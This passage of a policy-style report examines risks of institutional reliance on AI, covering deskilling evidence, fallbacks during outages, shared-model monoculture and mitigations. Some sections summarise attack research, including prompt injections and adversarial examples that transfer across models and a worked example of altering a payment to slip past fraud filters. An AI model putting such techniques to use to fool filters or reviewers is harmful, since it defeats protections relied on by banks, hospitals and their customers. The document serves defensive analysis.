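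The agencies had only 90 days, and the Department of Homeland Security's instructions did not cover all the steps. The department issued a better template in August 2024, which closed some of the gaps. GAO recommended in December that it quickly close the rest, and the department agreed. The recommendation was still open in February 2026, and the department expected to finish by 31 March 2027. It attributed the delay to a wider review of federal infrastructure policy. President Trump had also revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

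GAO's finding concerns the government's knowledge of the risks, not the security of any particular plant. Some utilities may have assessed their own systems well, but without comparable assessments the government cannot tell which ones have.

### The public record of attacks

As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker deceiving or corrupting an AI model that a power or water utility relied on. The closest precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, which did not involve AI. It changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant and hid the sabotage by sending false readings to the monitoring systems. Erba and colleagues also used false industrial readings to hide sabotage in their experiments.

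One possible reason for the lack of cases is that an intruder who controls the equipment has little need to deceive a model. In December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over operators' computers and opening circuit breakers, and staff restored the supply by hand. Another possible reason is that a successful deception leaves readings that look normal. A utility that keeps no record of its model's inputs may blame the damage on a worn part or a bad forecast.

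Attacks that use AI as a tool are distinct from vulnerabilities created by relying on AI. A criminal could use a language model to find a flaw in a pump controller at a waterworks that has no AI. CISA and its partners expect AI-enabled attacks on operational technology to increase, but such attacks would not be evidence that a utility's own models are easy to deceive.

The research company Gartner predicted in early 2026 that misconfigured AI would shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. The prediction concerns mistakes in setting up AI, so such a shutdown would not be evidence that attackers have started to target the models utilities rely on.

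## Lost skills and missing fallbacks

An attacker who cannot make a model give wrong answers may still do damage by making it unavailable. If a hospital can no longer read its scans in time without a model, a criminal only has to disable the model's servers and demand money. How much the hospital loses depends on its fallback, which is how staff do the work when the model is unavailable or they don't trust it.

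Operators may have to shut down a model that still runs because they no longer trust it. Suppose a bank discovers that an attacker has altered its fraud model's training data but cannot tell when. It can't safely restore an older version because it doesn't know which versions are clean. Until it finds out, it must either switch the model off or keep using one that may favour the attacker. If the bank has enough trained analysts, it can switch the model off the same day. Otherwise it may feel forced to keep the model running, which prolongs the original attack. Even a false claim of tampering could do harm if the bank cannot quickly disprove it.

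Hospitals have switched off AI models for reasons other than an attack. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated a widely used alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the pandemic had changed its patient population and the model was raising false alarms. Losing a model does the most harm when it works well and staff can no longer manage without it, and this hospital may not have lost much. Sánchez describes an independent test of a sepsis model from the same supplier, covering 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alarms were false.

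### How skill fades

People keep a skill by using it and finding out when they were wrong. *Ontological deskilling*, a 2026 paper on medical expertise, describes a common explanation of skill loss, in which automation deprives clinicians of repetition and correction. A radiologist who commits to her own reading before the biopsy result arrives can learn from the result if she was wrong. If she signs the model's reading instead, the result shows whether the model was right, but she never learns what her own answer would have been.

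Deskilling is a loss of unaided ability after a period of working with automation. It differs from over-reliance, which happens in a single decision while the model is in use and can occur even in a fully skilled person. To measure deskilling, researchers have to take the model away and compare people's work with what they did before they had it.

A skilled operator can also struggle because he has only been watching, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris demonstrated it in 1995 with a simulated driving task in which software helped people choose a route. When the software failed, people who had left the decisions to it understood the situation less well and took longer to decide than those who had stayed involved. An operator in this position may recover once he has caught up with events, but one who has lost his skills needs practice.

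In some emergencies, operators who take over from automation have no time to work out what is happening. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew lost control, and all 228 people on board died. Researchers often cite the crash as an out-of-the-loop failure, though contradictory instrument readings and limited training in hand-flying at high altitude also contributed.

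### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI causes deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was used, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. It excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the software.

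The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 (28.4 per cent) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

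Other factors may explain part of the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the first. The patients may have differed between the two periods in ways the adjustment missed, especially since the reason for the examination was unknown in 37 per cent of the unaided cases. The doctors may also have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they searched. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could partly be chance, since unusually high rates tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

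The published replies disagreed mostly about what the figures mean. In the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors who leave one task to a reliable tool may shift their attention to others, such as inspecting more of the bowel wall. They considered this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or misleading. Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried. They cited an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, which suggests that they waited for its marks instead of searching. In a joint reply, Budzyń and colleagues said that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that only rigorous trials could settle whether the effect is real.

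### Studies that found no lasting loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The Norwegian figures count examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so only the changes within each row of the table can be compared with the Polish results.

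| Endoscopists | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after AI arrived (Poland) or after its removal (Norway) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse without AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the software's marks, and that habit may fade once the software is permanently removed. But an outage is more like the Polish arrangement, because people lose the software while they are still used to it.

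The Norwegian results don't rule out a substantial loss either. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors gained an average of 17 months of experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some deskilling. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

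*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed examinations at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023 and found no decline in unaided detection. Doctors may also have gained experience during those three years. Together, the studies make a large, permanent loss of colonoscopy skill seem less likely than the Polish figures alone did, but they do not show what happens in the first weeks without the software.

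### Pilots' hands and pilots' thinking

Airlines automated much of their pilots' work decades before hospitals adopted AI. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots could still scan their instruments and steer by hand reasonably well, although only two practised even occasionally with the autopilot and the steering guidance display both switched off.

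The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying, such as keeping track of their position, deciding on the next step and recognising a failed instrument. When they flew the arrival route by hand, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, by an average of 732 feet. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, they strayed that far in 5 of 32 cases, by an average of 4,686 feet. Five errors in each condition are too few for a precise comparison, and Casner and colleagues had no measurements from before the pilots worked with automation. The pattern still fits a 1971 experiment in which newly trained pilots stopped flying for four months and kept their hand skills much better than their memory for procedures.

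The pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7 per cent without the aids. Their performance on the thinking tasks was associated with how often their minds wandered under automation. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing.

Manual skills fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a landing approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots, who may make only two or three landings a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. A bank or hospital that outsources judgement mostly gives up mental work, so it should expect less from its veterans' long experience than a flying school might.

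People can also misjudge how much skill they have lost. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which pilots believed they were still highly skilled at instrument flying, but performed every manoeuvre below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. Staff who tell a manager that they could cope without the model may therefore be sincere but wrong.

### Trainees who never learn the work

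A person who has never worked without a model has no earlier skill to recover. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* calls this "never-skilling", in which trainees skip the effort of reaching a diagnosis themselves and may never form a sound understanding of how diseases behave. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* raises the same concern about ultrasound, where trainees who measure only with AI may never be able to tell when it is wrong. The paper acknowledges there is no direct evidence of deskilling among ultrasound staff.

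Routine use of AI can leave trainees with few unaided cases. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research that put the experience needed to detect adenomas adequately at 325 colonoscopies for male patients and 539 for female patients. A trainee who examines 300 men a year would reach 325 in 13 months. If the software is on in nine out of ten examinations, the same trainee would need almost 11 years to complete 325 without it.

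That calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that trainees learn nothing from examinations with AI. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees practised stitching a kidney wound while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They outperformed a control group on six key measures in the final test, when the guidance was off. These trainees still did the stitching themselves, whereas a model that delivers a finished diagnosis gives trainees much less to practise.

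### Power cuts and paper records

The Ukrainian power companies attacked on 23 December 2015 were able to fall back on manual operation. The attackers opened circuit breakers remotely and also wiped computers and damaged the equipment that carried commands to some substations, so the control rooms could not simply close the breakers again. Staff drove to the substations and closed them by hand, restoring power within about six hours.

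This recovery required breakers that could be operated by hand and enough trained staff to reach the sites. Even so, the companies had to run parts of their networks manually for months. Kim Zetter, who reconstructed the attack for *Wired* in 2016, noted that many American power systems have no manual backup and might take longer to recover. No AI was involved in Ukraine. A company whose staff had relied on a model to balance its grid would face a harder task than closing breakers, because it would have to decide which areas to reconnect first and how much load the lines could bear.

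Hospitals have more experience of computer outages, mostly from technical faults and ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. They normally fall back on paper. In 2018, Larsen and colleagues examined 76 patient-safety reports linked to failures of electronic records. In 46 per cent of them, either the hospital had no procedure for such a failure or staff had not followed the one it had. Almost half the reports concerned laboratory tests, where a handwritten request or result can easily get lost.

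Working on paper also slows hospitals down. After a ransomware attack in October 2020, the University of Vermont Medical Center went without its electronic records for nearly a month and had to send many chemotherapy patients home. The health economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks reduced the number of patients hospitals treated by about a fifth in the first week and killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. These hospitals lost records and equipment, but their doctors could still diagnose patients. A hospital that relied on AI for diagnoses would also need doctors who could make them without it.

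### When an AI service goes down

Outages of commercial AI services are common enough to plan for. On 10 June 2025, many users had trouble reaching ChatGPT for more than ten hours after a routine update cut servers off from the network. On 18 November 2025, a fault at the internet company Cloudflare made ChatGPT and many other websites unreachable for several hours. A file that supplied data to a machine-learning model for recognising automated traffic had grown too large, and the software that read it crashed. Public transport operators in New Jersey and France were among those that reported problems with their websites.

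There appears to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which the loss of an AI service alone stopped a hospital, bank or utility from doing essential work. One reason may be that these institutions still make limited use of such services for critical functions, as the Financial Stability Board found for generative AI in finance. Another may be that an outage can do harm that nobody records. If a clinic's detection software is down for a week, doctors find fewer growths, but no patient with a missed growth learns that the software would have found it.

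### What a fallback is worth

A simple formula puts a figure on such hidden losses:

loss = length of outage × (performance with the model − performance without it)

Suppose a clinic does 50 colonoscopies a day and loses its detection software for 20 working days, or 1,000 examinations. If its doctors find adenomas in 32 per cent of patients with the software and 28 per cent without it, the outage leaves about 40 additional patients with undetected adenomas. If years of reliance have lowered the unaided rate to 22 per cent, the same outage leaves about 100.

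With the software on, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it was introduced. If they had kept that earlier rate, an outage would not have reduced detection. At their later unaided rate of 22.4 per cent, adenomas would go undetected in 29 more patients per 1,000 during an outage. Both differences are uncertain. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which the software helped doctors regardless of their skill. If that is typical, even clinics with excellent doctors would find fewer adenomas during an outage.

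The same formula shows why a fallback discourages extortion. If a hospital loses a million dollars a day without its model and needs ten days to restore it, any ransom below 10 million dollars looks cheaper than refusing, provided the criminals keep their word. A fallback that preserves 70 per cent of the model's contribution lowers that limit to 3 million. If the chance of such an attack is 5 per cent a year, the fallback saves an average of 350,000 dollars a year (0.05 × 7 million), which the hospital can compare with the cost of extra staff and regular practice without AI.

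Real losses don't grow as evenly as the formula implies. A laboratory may be able to postpone work for a day without harm but not for a week, and rusty staff may improve after a few days of practice. The attacker also has some control over both factors. He can prolong the outage by destroying backups. If he already has access and the staff's skills are fading, he can increase the damage by waiting another year.

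## Many institutions relying on the same models

Shared-model dependence means that many institutions use the same model, data or supplier, so a weakness at one may exist at all of them. For example, a hospital that loses its scan-reading model can send urgent cases to another hospital, unless that hospital relies on the same model.

If several banks rent the same model for checking passports, a forgery that gets past one bank gets past the others. Banks with different models can still share a weakness if developers trained those models on the same data, with the same gaps or poisoned examples. Even models with nothing else in common may come from one supplier, whose faulty update or outage affects every customer. A bank knows who its supplier is, but it may not know which data or underlying model the supplier used.

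### Twenty banks and one forgery

Suppose an attacker sends the same forged application to 20 banks, and each bank's model has a 1 per cent chance of accepting it. On average, 0.2 banks (20 × 0.01) would accept the forgery, whether or not the banks share a model. Sharing a model makes it more likely that many banks accept it at once.

| Arrangement | Average number fooled | Chance that at least one bank is fooled | Chance that all 20 are fooled |
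|---|---|---|---|
| Models err independently | 0.2 | 18% | 1 in 10⁴⁰ |
| Half of each bank's risk comes from a common weakness | 0.2 | 10% | 1 in 200 |
| All banks share one model | 0.2 | 1% | 1 in 100 |

If a forgery has a 1% chance of fooling any given model, 20 banks that share one model are less likely to suffer any loss from it than 20 banks with separate models, but far more likely to all suffer losses at once. The chance that all 20 separate models fail is 1 in 10⁴⁰ (0.01²⁰) only if their failures are completely independent. If the models have even half of their risk in common, the chance of a joint failure is already close to what it would be with a single shared model.

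A shared model also lets the attacker rehearse at the bank with the weakest monitoring before he tries the other 19.

### Monoculture without an attacker

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term "monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from agriculture, where a single disease can destroy a crop of similar plants. The paper examines whether sharing an algorithm could do harm even without the equivalent of such a disease.

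In a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates, and chance decides which firm chooses first. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own recruiter instead, it gets an independent ranking and can usually hire that recruiter's first choice. Under certain conditions, this benefit outweighs a small advantage in accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that both firms may still adopt the algorithm, because it is the better option for each whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if they kept their recruiters.

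The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small. In one example with three candidates, sharing lowered the total value of the people hired by about 4 per cent. Under some other assumptions about ranking errors, it made no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. Neither model includes an attacker, so these results cover only ordinary conditions.

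*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) compares the share of people whom every model fails with the share expected if the models erred independently. For example, if three lenders each wrongly reject 10 per cent of applicants and their errors are independent, all three would wrongly reject the same 0.1 per cent. If the real share is 2 per cent, wrongful rejection by all three is 20 times as common as expected.

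In experiments with German credit records and US census data, models trained on the same sample were generally more likely to fail the same people than models trained on separate samples. The two groups had almost identical error rates, so a buyer who tested each model's accuracy would not have noticed the difference. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. In the image tests, models trained from scratch on one small collection were more likely to fail the same people than models built on a shared foundation.

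If every bank's face check rejects a genuine customer, changing banks will not help. The opposite error is worse for security, because an impostor whom every check accepts can open an account at each bank.

### Different vendors, similar mistakes

Commercial products from competing companies also fail on the same inputs. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined products from 2020 to 2022 that classified speech, faces or text. On one set of spoken digits, the products of Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates between 22 and 47 per cent. All three would have failed on about 2.7 per cent of the recordings if their errors had been independent, but they all failed on 12.9 per cent.

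Improving one product seldom helped with these joint failures. On average, only 10 per cent of a product's improvements were on cases that both competitors got wrong, although these made up 27 per cent of the cases it could have improved on. The researchers easily labelled the faces that all three products got wrong, so a human check might have caught some of these errors. But people also get the same cases wrong as each other. On a set of skin images, dermatologists' results were even more alike than those of the models.

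*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison, using multiple-choice questions from two public rankings of language models. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Ranking | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
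| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When both erred, a model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, but a bank that bought both for variety would have gained almost no variety from the second.

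Random guessing is a low standard of comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and some questions are harder for everyone. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same two rankings and allowed for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases the models agreed slightly less than expected. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so their method counts a blind spot shared by all the models as question difficulty. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, and their similarity appeared only when other companies' models were included. The data could not settle whether the models agreed because they shared blind spots or because the questions were hard.

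Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 newer models on ten tests, allowing for wrong answers that most models tend to choose. Even the pairs whose ordinary writing was least similar in structure agreed on wrong answers more than expected, though the excess was smaller than for more similar pairs. The expected agreement is calculated from each model's overall error rate, so hard questions could still explain part of the excess.

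If a bank buys a second model as a backup, it matters little why both models make the same errors, because the backup fails on those cases either way. The reason matters more when an employee reviews those cases. She may catch an error that only models make, but she is less likely to catch one caused by a document that people also find difficult.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

These tests used ordinary questions, whereas an attacker looks for inputs that cause errors. An adversarial example made for one model often works on another because both have learned similar patterns. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two simple models that learned to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The models were trained on different parts of the same collection but ended up with similar weights, so a change that misled one would probably mislead the other.

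An attack designed for the fraud filter described earlier can also work on a competitor's filter. The first filter computes 4x₁ − 6x₂ from the size of the payment and the age of the account, and blocks any payment that scores above zero. Suppose the competitor's filter computes 5x₁ − 7x₂. It gives the original fraudulent payment (0.60 and 0.35) a score of 0.55 and blocks it. The altered payment (0.55 and 0.40) scores −0.05 and gets through, although the attacker has never seen the competitor's filter.

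Large neural networks may share weaknesses even when different companies train them separately. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), images contain faint patterns that help a model give the right answer but that a small change can reverse. Because these patterns are in the data, separate models tend to learn them. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes a geometric explanation. A model's decision boundary separates inputs that get different answers. Researchers found that two models' boundaries were closer to each other, on average, than ordinary inputs were to either one, so a change that pushes an input across one boundary will often push it across both.

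In 2016, *Transferability in Machine Learning* showed that inputs designed to fool one model could also fool models that Amazon and Google trained and hosted, even when the attacker didn't know which techniques the companies used. Another paper from that year, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that attacks meant to cause any error transferred between models far more easily than attacks meant to produce one particular wrong answer. This difference doesn't protect a fraud filter that can only approve or block a payment, because any error on a fraudulent payment lets it through.

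Attacks designed to produce a particular answer have also improved. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested altered pictures on three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The attack succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time on average. Success rates can vary widely between models. In the medical tests, altered images worked far more often on GPT-5 than on Claude 4 Sonnet.

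Hidden instructions that work on one model often work on others as well. In *It's a TRAP!* (2025), a test of AI agents that browse the web, prompt injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5 per cent of the time, compared with 39.1 per cent for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1, a less resistant model. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on the most resistant model available and expect it to work on many others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on a public competition, found that models from the same company had especially similar weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) points out that competitions may exaggerate how well attacks transfer between models, since participants can adapt a successful attack to the next model.

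Some differences between models make them less likely to share vulnerabilities. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that attacks carried over poorly between image models trained with different objectives, such as naming the object in a picture and filling in its missing parts. A buyer who wants models with different vulnerabilities would therefore learn more from how each model was trained than from which vendor sells it.

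### Herding in financial markets

Prices stay fairly steady when investors interpret the same news differently, because those who want to sell can find others who want to buy. If most funds use models that respond to a headline in the same way, their sell orders arrive together and the price drops until someone else is willing to buy. This herding can happen without an attack, but an attacker can also provoke it with a false report.

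*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* gives an idea of how little variety such a group may have. In this 2026 study, ten agents built on one language model bet on the answers to 50 questions. A standard formula converts the correlation between their errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten agents with a correlation of about 0.68 are equivalent to only 1.4 independent agents, and 20 agents are still equivalent to only 1.4. The group of ten was right 67.6 per cent of the time and a single agent 70.2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error, so the extra nine agents brought no visible benefit.

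The Bank of England's *Financial stability in focus: artificial intelligence in the financial system* warned in April 2025 that common weaknesses in models could lead many firms to misprice credit, and that advanced trading strategies could make firms act increasingly alike. Participants in a workshop of the Bank's AI Consortium, a forum for discussing AI with the industry, said similar models could cause correlated errors "even across different vendors", according to the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* of October 2025. The language-model comparisons give some support to that concern.

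Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected this and said it was running simulations. Its tests will focus on herding that could deepen a sell-off when markets are already under stress. The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) adds that the committee criticised the finance ministry, which had not committed to bringing major AI and cloud companies under Britain's rules for critical suppliers by the end of 2026.

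The Financial Stability Board (FSB) found that a small number of companies provide the specialised hardware, cloud services and pre-trained models behind generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *FSB and BIS Warn Financial Authorities About Potential Risks of AI*. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that the board considers dependence on suppliers and correlation in markets particularly difficult to monitor. A regulator may therefore not know how many banks a flaw in one model would affect. In his August letter to the G20, the FSB's chair also called for resilience among critical suppliers.

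### Shared forecasts and local plants

Electricity companies with separate demand models may still share a weather service. Suppose four neighbouring companies each make a typical forecasting error of 500 megawatts. If the errors are independent, some forecasts are too high while others are too low, and the typical error for the region is 1,000 megawatts (500 × √4). If all four companies rely on the same falsified temperatures, their forecasts are all too high or all too low, and the errors add up to 2,000 megawatts. When the forecasts are too low, none of the companies has spare power to sell to the others.

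Models that detect tampering inside a plant vary more from site to site, because utilities usually train them on the plant's own readings. An intruder who has learned to fool one plant's detector, as in Erba and colleagues' experiments, would have to repeat much of that work at the next plant. This protection weakens if a supplier builds the same pre-trained model into controllers it sells to hundreds of utilities.

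### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

A fault at one supplier can spread to many institutions, as has already happened with ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, a program that protects computers against intruders. Windows computers that installed it crashed and could not restart normally. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment.

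The comparison fits well when institutions depend on the same AI supplier. Institutions with little else in common had chosen the same product, and automatic updates brought them the same fault within minutes. An AI supplier that sends a faulty or tampered model to all its customers could cause a similar failure.

The CrowdStrike outage is a less apt comparison for an attack that successfully deceives a model. The crashes were obvious, whereas a model that accepts forged passports keeps running normally. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but retraining a model may not completely remove a weakness. Apple and Linux computers kept working because the file affected only Windows. A bank that keeps a second vendor's model in reserve cannot count on the same protection, because an attack that fools one model may also fool the other.

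### One strong model or twenty weak ones

Sharing a model can also improve security. A supplier with 20 banks as customers can spread the cost of specialists and testing across all of them, and it may notice the same attack at several banks when each bank alone would see only one odd case. If the supplier hosts the model, it can fix it for every bank at once. If each bank had a separate model, each would have to learn of the attack and fix its own, and the attacker could keep targeting the banks that hadn't yet done so.

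Variety may also require some institutions to accept weaker models. In simulated hiring, Kim and colleagues found that employers chose the best people when each used a recent, accurate model from a different company, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models. Employers did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

Whether a shared model is safer than separate ones depends on how much worse a joint failure is than separate failures. Suppose an attack has a 1 per cent chance of fooling a model shared by 20 banks, but a 5 per cent chance of fooling each of 20 independent models. If each deceived bank loses a million dollars and nothing else happens, the expected loss is 200,000 dollars with the shared model and 1 million with the separate ones. But if all 20 banks are deceived at once, they may stop lending to one another or lose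 their customers' trust. The shared model becomes the worse choice once a joint failure costs more than 100 million dollars, five times the banks' direct losses. A simultaneous stop to payments could easily exceed that amount, though a few forged accounts at each bank would be unlikely to.

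## Measures that limit the damage

A bank has little control over how many other banks rely on the same model, but it can choose which evidence it accepts, what the model may do with it, and who checks the result. The chance of harm is the product of the chances that an attacker reaches the model, fools it and gets past the reviewer, so halving any one of them halves the chance of harm. An organisation can therefore start with whichever is cheapest to reduce.

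### Replacing judgement with proof

Software can calculate the answers to some questions that organisations put to a model, such as whether somebody has altered a file. Digital signatures make this possible. A hospital scanner can hold a secret number, the private key, and use it to compute a signature from each image. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed. Signing images inside the scanner would therefore reveal whether an intruder had added a fake tumour as an image crossed the hospital's network. DICOM, the usual standard for medical images, has long allowed signatures, but few hospitals use them, partly because scanners, archives and viewing software must all support them.

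A passport's chip holds the owner's photograph and details, digitally signed by the issuing state, and many phones can read it. A bank that reads the chip no longer needs a model to judge whether a picture of the printed page looks genuine. Some chips also contain a private key that never leaves them, which lets the bank check that the applicant has the original passport and not a copy of its data. The bank must still establish that the applicant is the person in the photograph.

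Staff can check a payment request by calling the requester on a number already on file. The call needs no cryptography, takes a few minutes, and could have stopped the Arup fraud. It fails if the attacker has taken over the phone line or changed the number on file. To guard against a changed number, a bank might refuse to rely on one that was updated in the past few days.

A signature shows only that the holder of a key signed the data and that nobody has changed them since. A thief who steals a scanner's key can sign any forgery, and staff who trust signatures may examine it less carefully. The hospital can cancel the key once it notices the theft, but it must then doubt every image signed with that key since the theft. Giving each scanner its own key, stored in tamper-resistant hardware, confines the damage to one machine. False enrolment is harder to repair, because if an authority issues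 a passport with a morphed photograph, the signature is valid and later checks will confirm it. A signature also cannot show that a shadow on a scan is cancer or that a borrower will repay.

### Limits outside the model

An organisation can also limit the damage a deceived model can do. Suppose an AI agent may pay only approved suppliers, up to 5,000 dollars per payment and 20,000 dollars a day. If separate software enforces these limits and the agent cannot change them, even an attacker who fully controls the model can misdirect at most 20,000 dollars a day. Writing the limits into the model's instructions is much weaker, as the Freysa game showed. Even with enforced limits, an attacker could take 600,000 dollars in 30 days, so the organisation also needs a monthly limit or someone who compares payments with deliveries.

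Limits take up staff time. If the company makes 1,000 payments a day, 3 per cent exceed the limit and each of those takes ten minutes to approve, the approvals take five hours a day. A higher limit saves time but raises the possible loss.

Hired attackers can find a model's weak points before criminals do, but their failures don't prove that the model is safe. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an attacker with 200 tries would probably succeed at least once. Real attackers also learn from failures, so their chances may be better. The tests need repeating whenever the supplier changes the model. They should also cover the reviewer's software and login, since Ditz and colleagues count simulated attacks on every component among the established ways to protect a system.

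Testers also need a way to warn other users of the same model. For ordinary software, a public catalogue called CVE gives each known flaw a number, and security products search an organisation's computers for the numbered flaws. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) found no clear line of communication between the academics who knew about flaws in machine learning and the people who ran the systems. This has improved somewhat. In 2025, for example, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant received a CVE number. But a number helps most when the supplier can fix the flaw. For many weaknesses in models, users can only filter the inputs, restrict the model or stop using it.

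### A first opinion without the model

A reviewer who records her own answer before seeing the model's cannot simply copy it. In 2022, Fogliato and colleagues tested this approach with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to give a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether its advice was right or wrong, so they became more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. That independence is useful against an attacker, but it loses some of the benefit of good advice on ordinary cases. Recording an answer first also takes up much of the time that the model was supposed to save.

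A hospital can also use its doctors' first answers to track how often they disagree with the model. A sudden rise in disagreement is a reason to investigate. If doctors see the model's advice before answering, their agreement with it can hide the change.

Other designs force people to pause, for example by delaying the AI's advice or showing it only on request. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that such designs, including one that required people to give their own answer first, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so hospital staff who are allowed to choose may avoid the designs that protect against over-reliance. The participants were online volunteers choosing ingredients for meals, so the results may not apply to diagnosis.

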